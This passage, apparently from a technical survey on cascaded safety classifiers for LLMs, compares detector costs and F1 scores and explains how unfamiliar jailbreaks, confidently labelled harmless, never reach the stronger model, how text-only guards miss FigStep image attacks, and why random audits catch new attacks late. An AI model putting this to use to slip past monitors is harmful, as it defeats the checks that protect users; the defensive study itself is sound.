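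Some cascades forward uncertain inputs instead of suspicious ones. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a simple probe estimates the probability of harm, and the system does further computation only if that probability lies between a threshold τ and 1 − τ. This works badly when the first stage gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a text classifier costing $2.77 per million requests with a fine-tuned language model costing $13.54. On familiar jailbreaks, their F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.968 and 0.974. On unfamiliar ones, the cheaper classifier's F1 was 0.435, and forwarding 20% of inputs to a stronger model raised it only to 0.573. The classifier didn't recognise the new attacks' vocabulary and labelled many of them harmless with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the stronger model.

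For multimodal inputs, the first stage also has to check the image. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 takes 19 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, according to *Exstill*, but Prompt Guard 2 reads only text. It would probably let through a FigStep attack, which puts the harmful request in the image.

An operator could look for such misses by sending a random sample of passed inputs to the second detector. In the example, KCD misses 59 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Checking 1% of the passed inputs would add almost 9,000 checks and include, on average, fewer than one of those 59. Random checks would therefore reveal a new kind of attack only after it had become fairly common.
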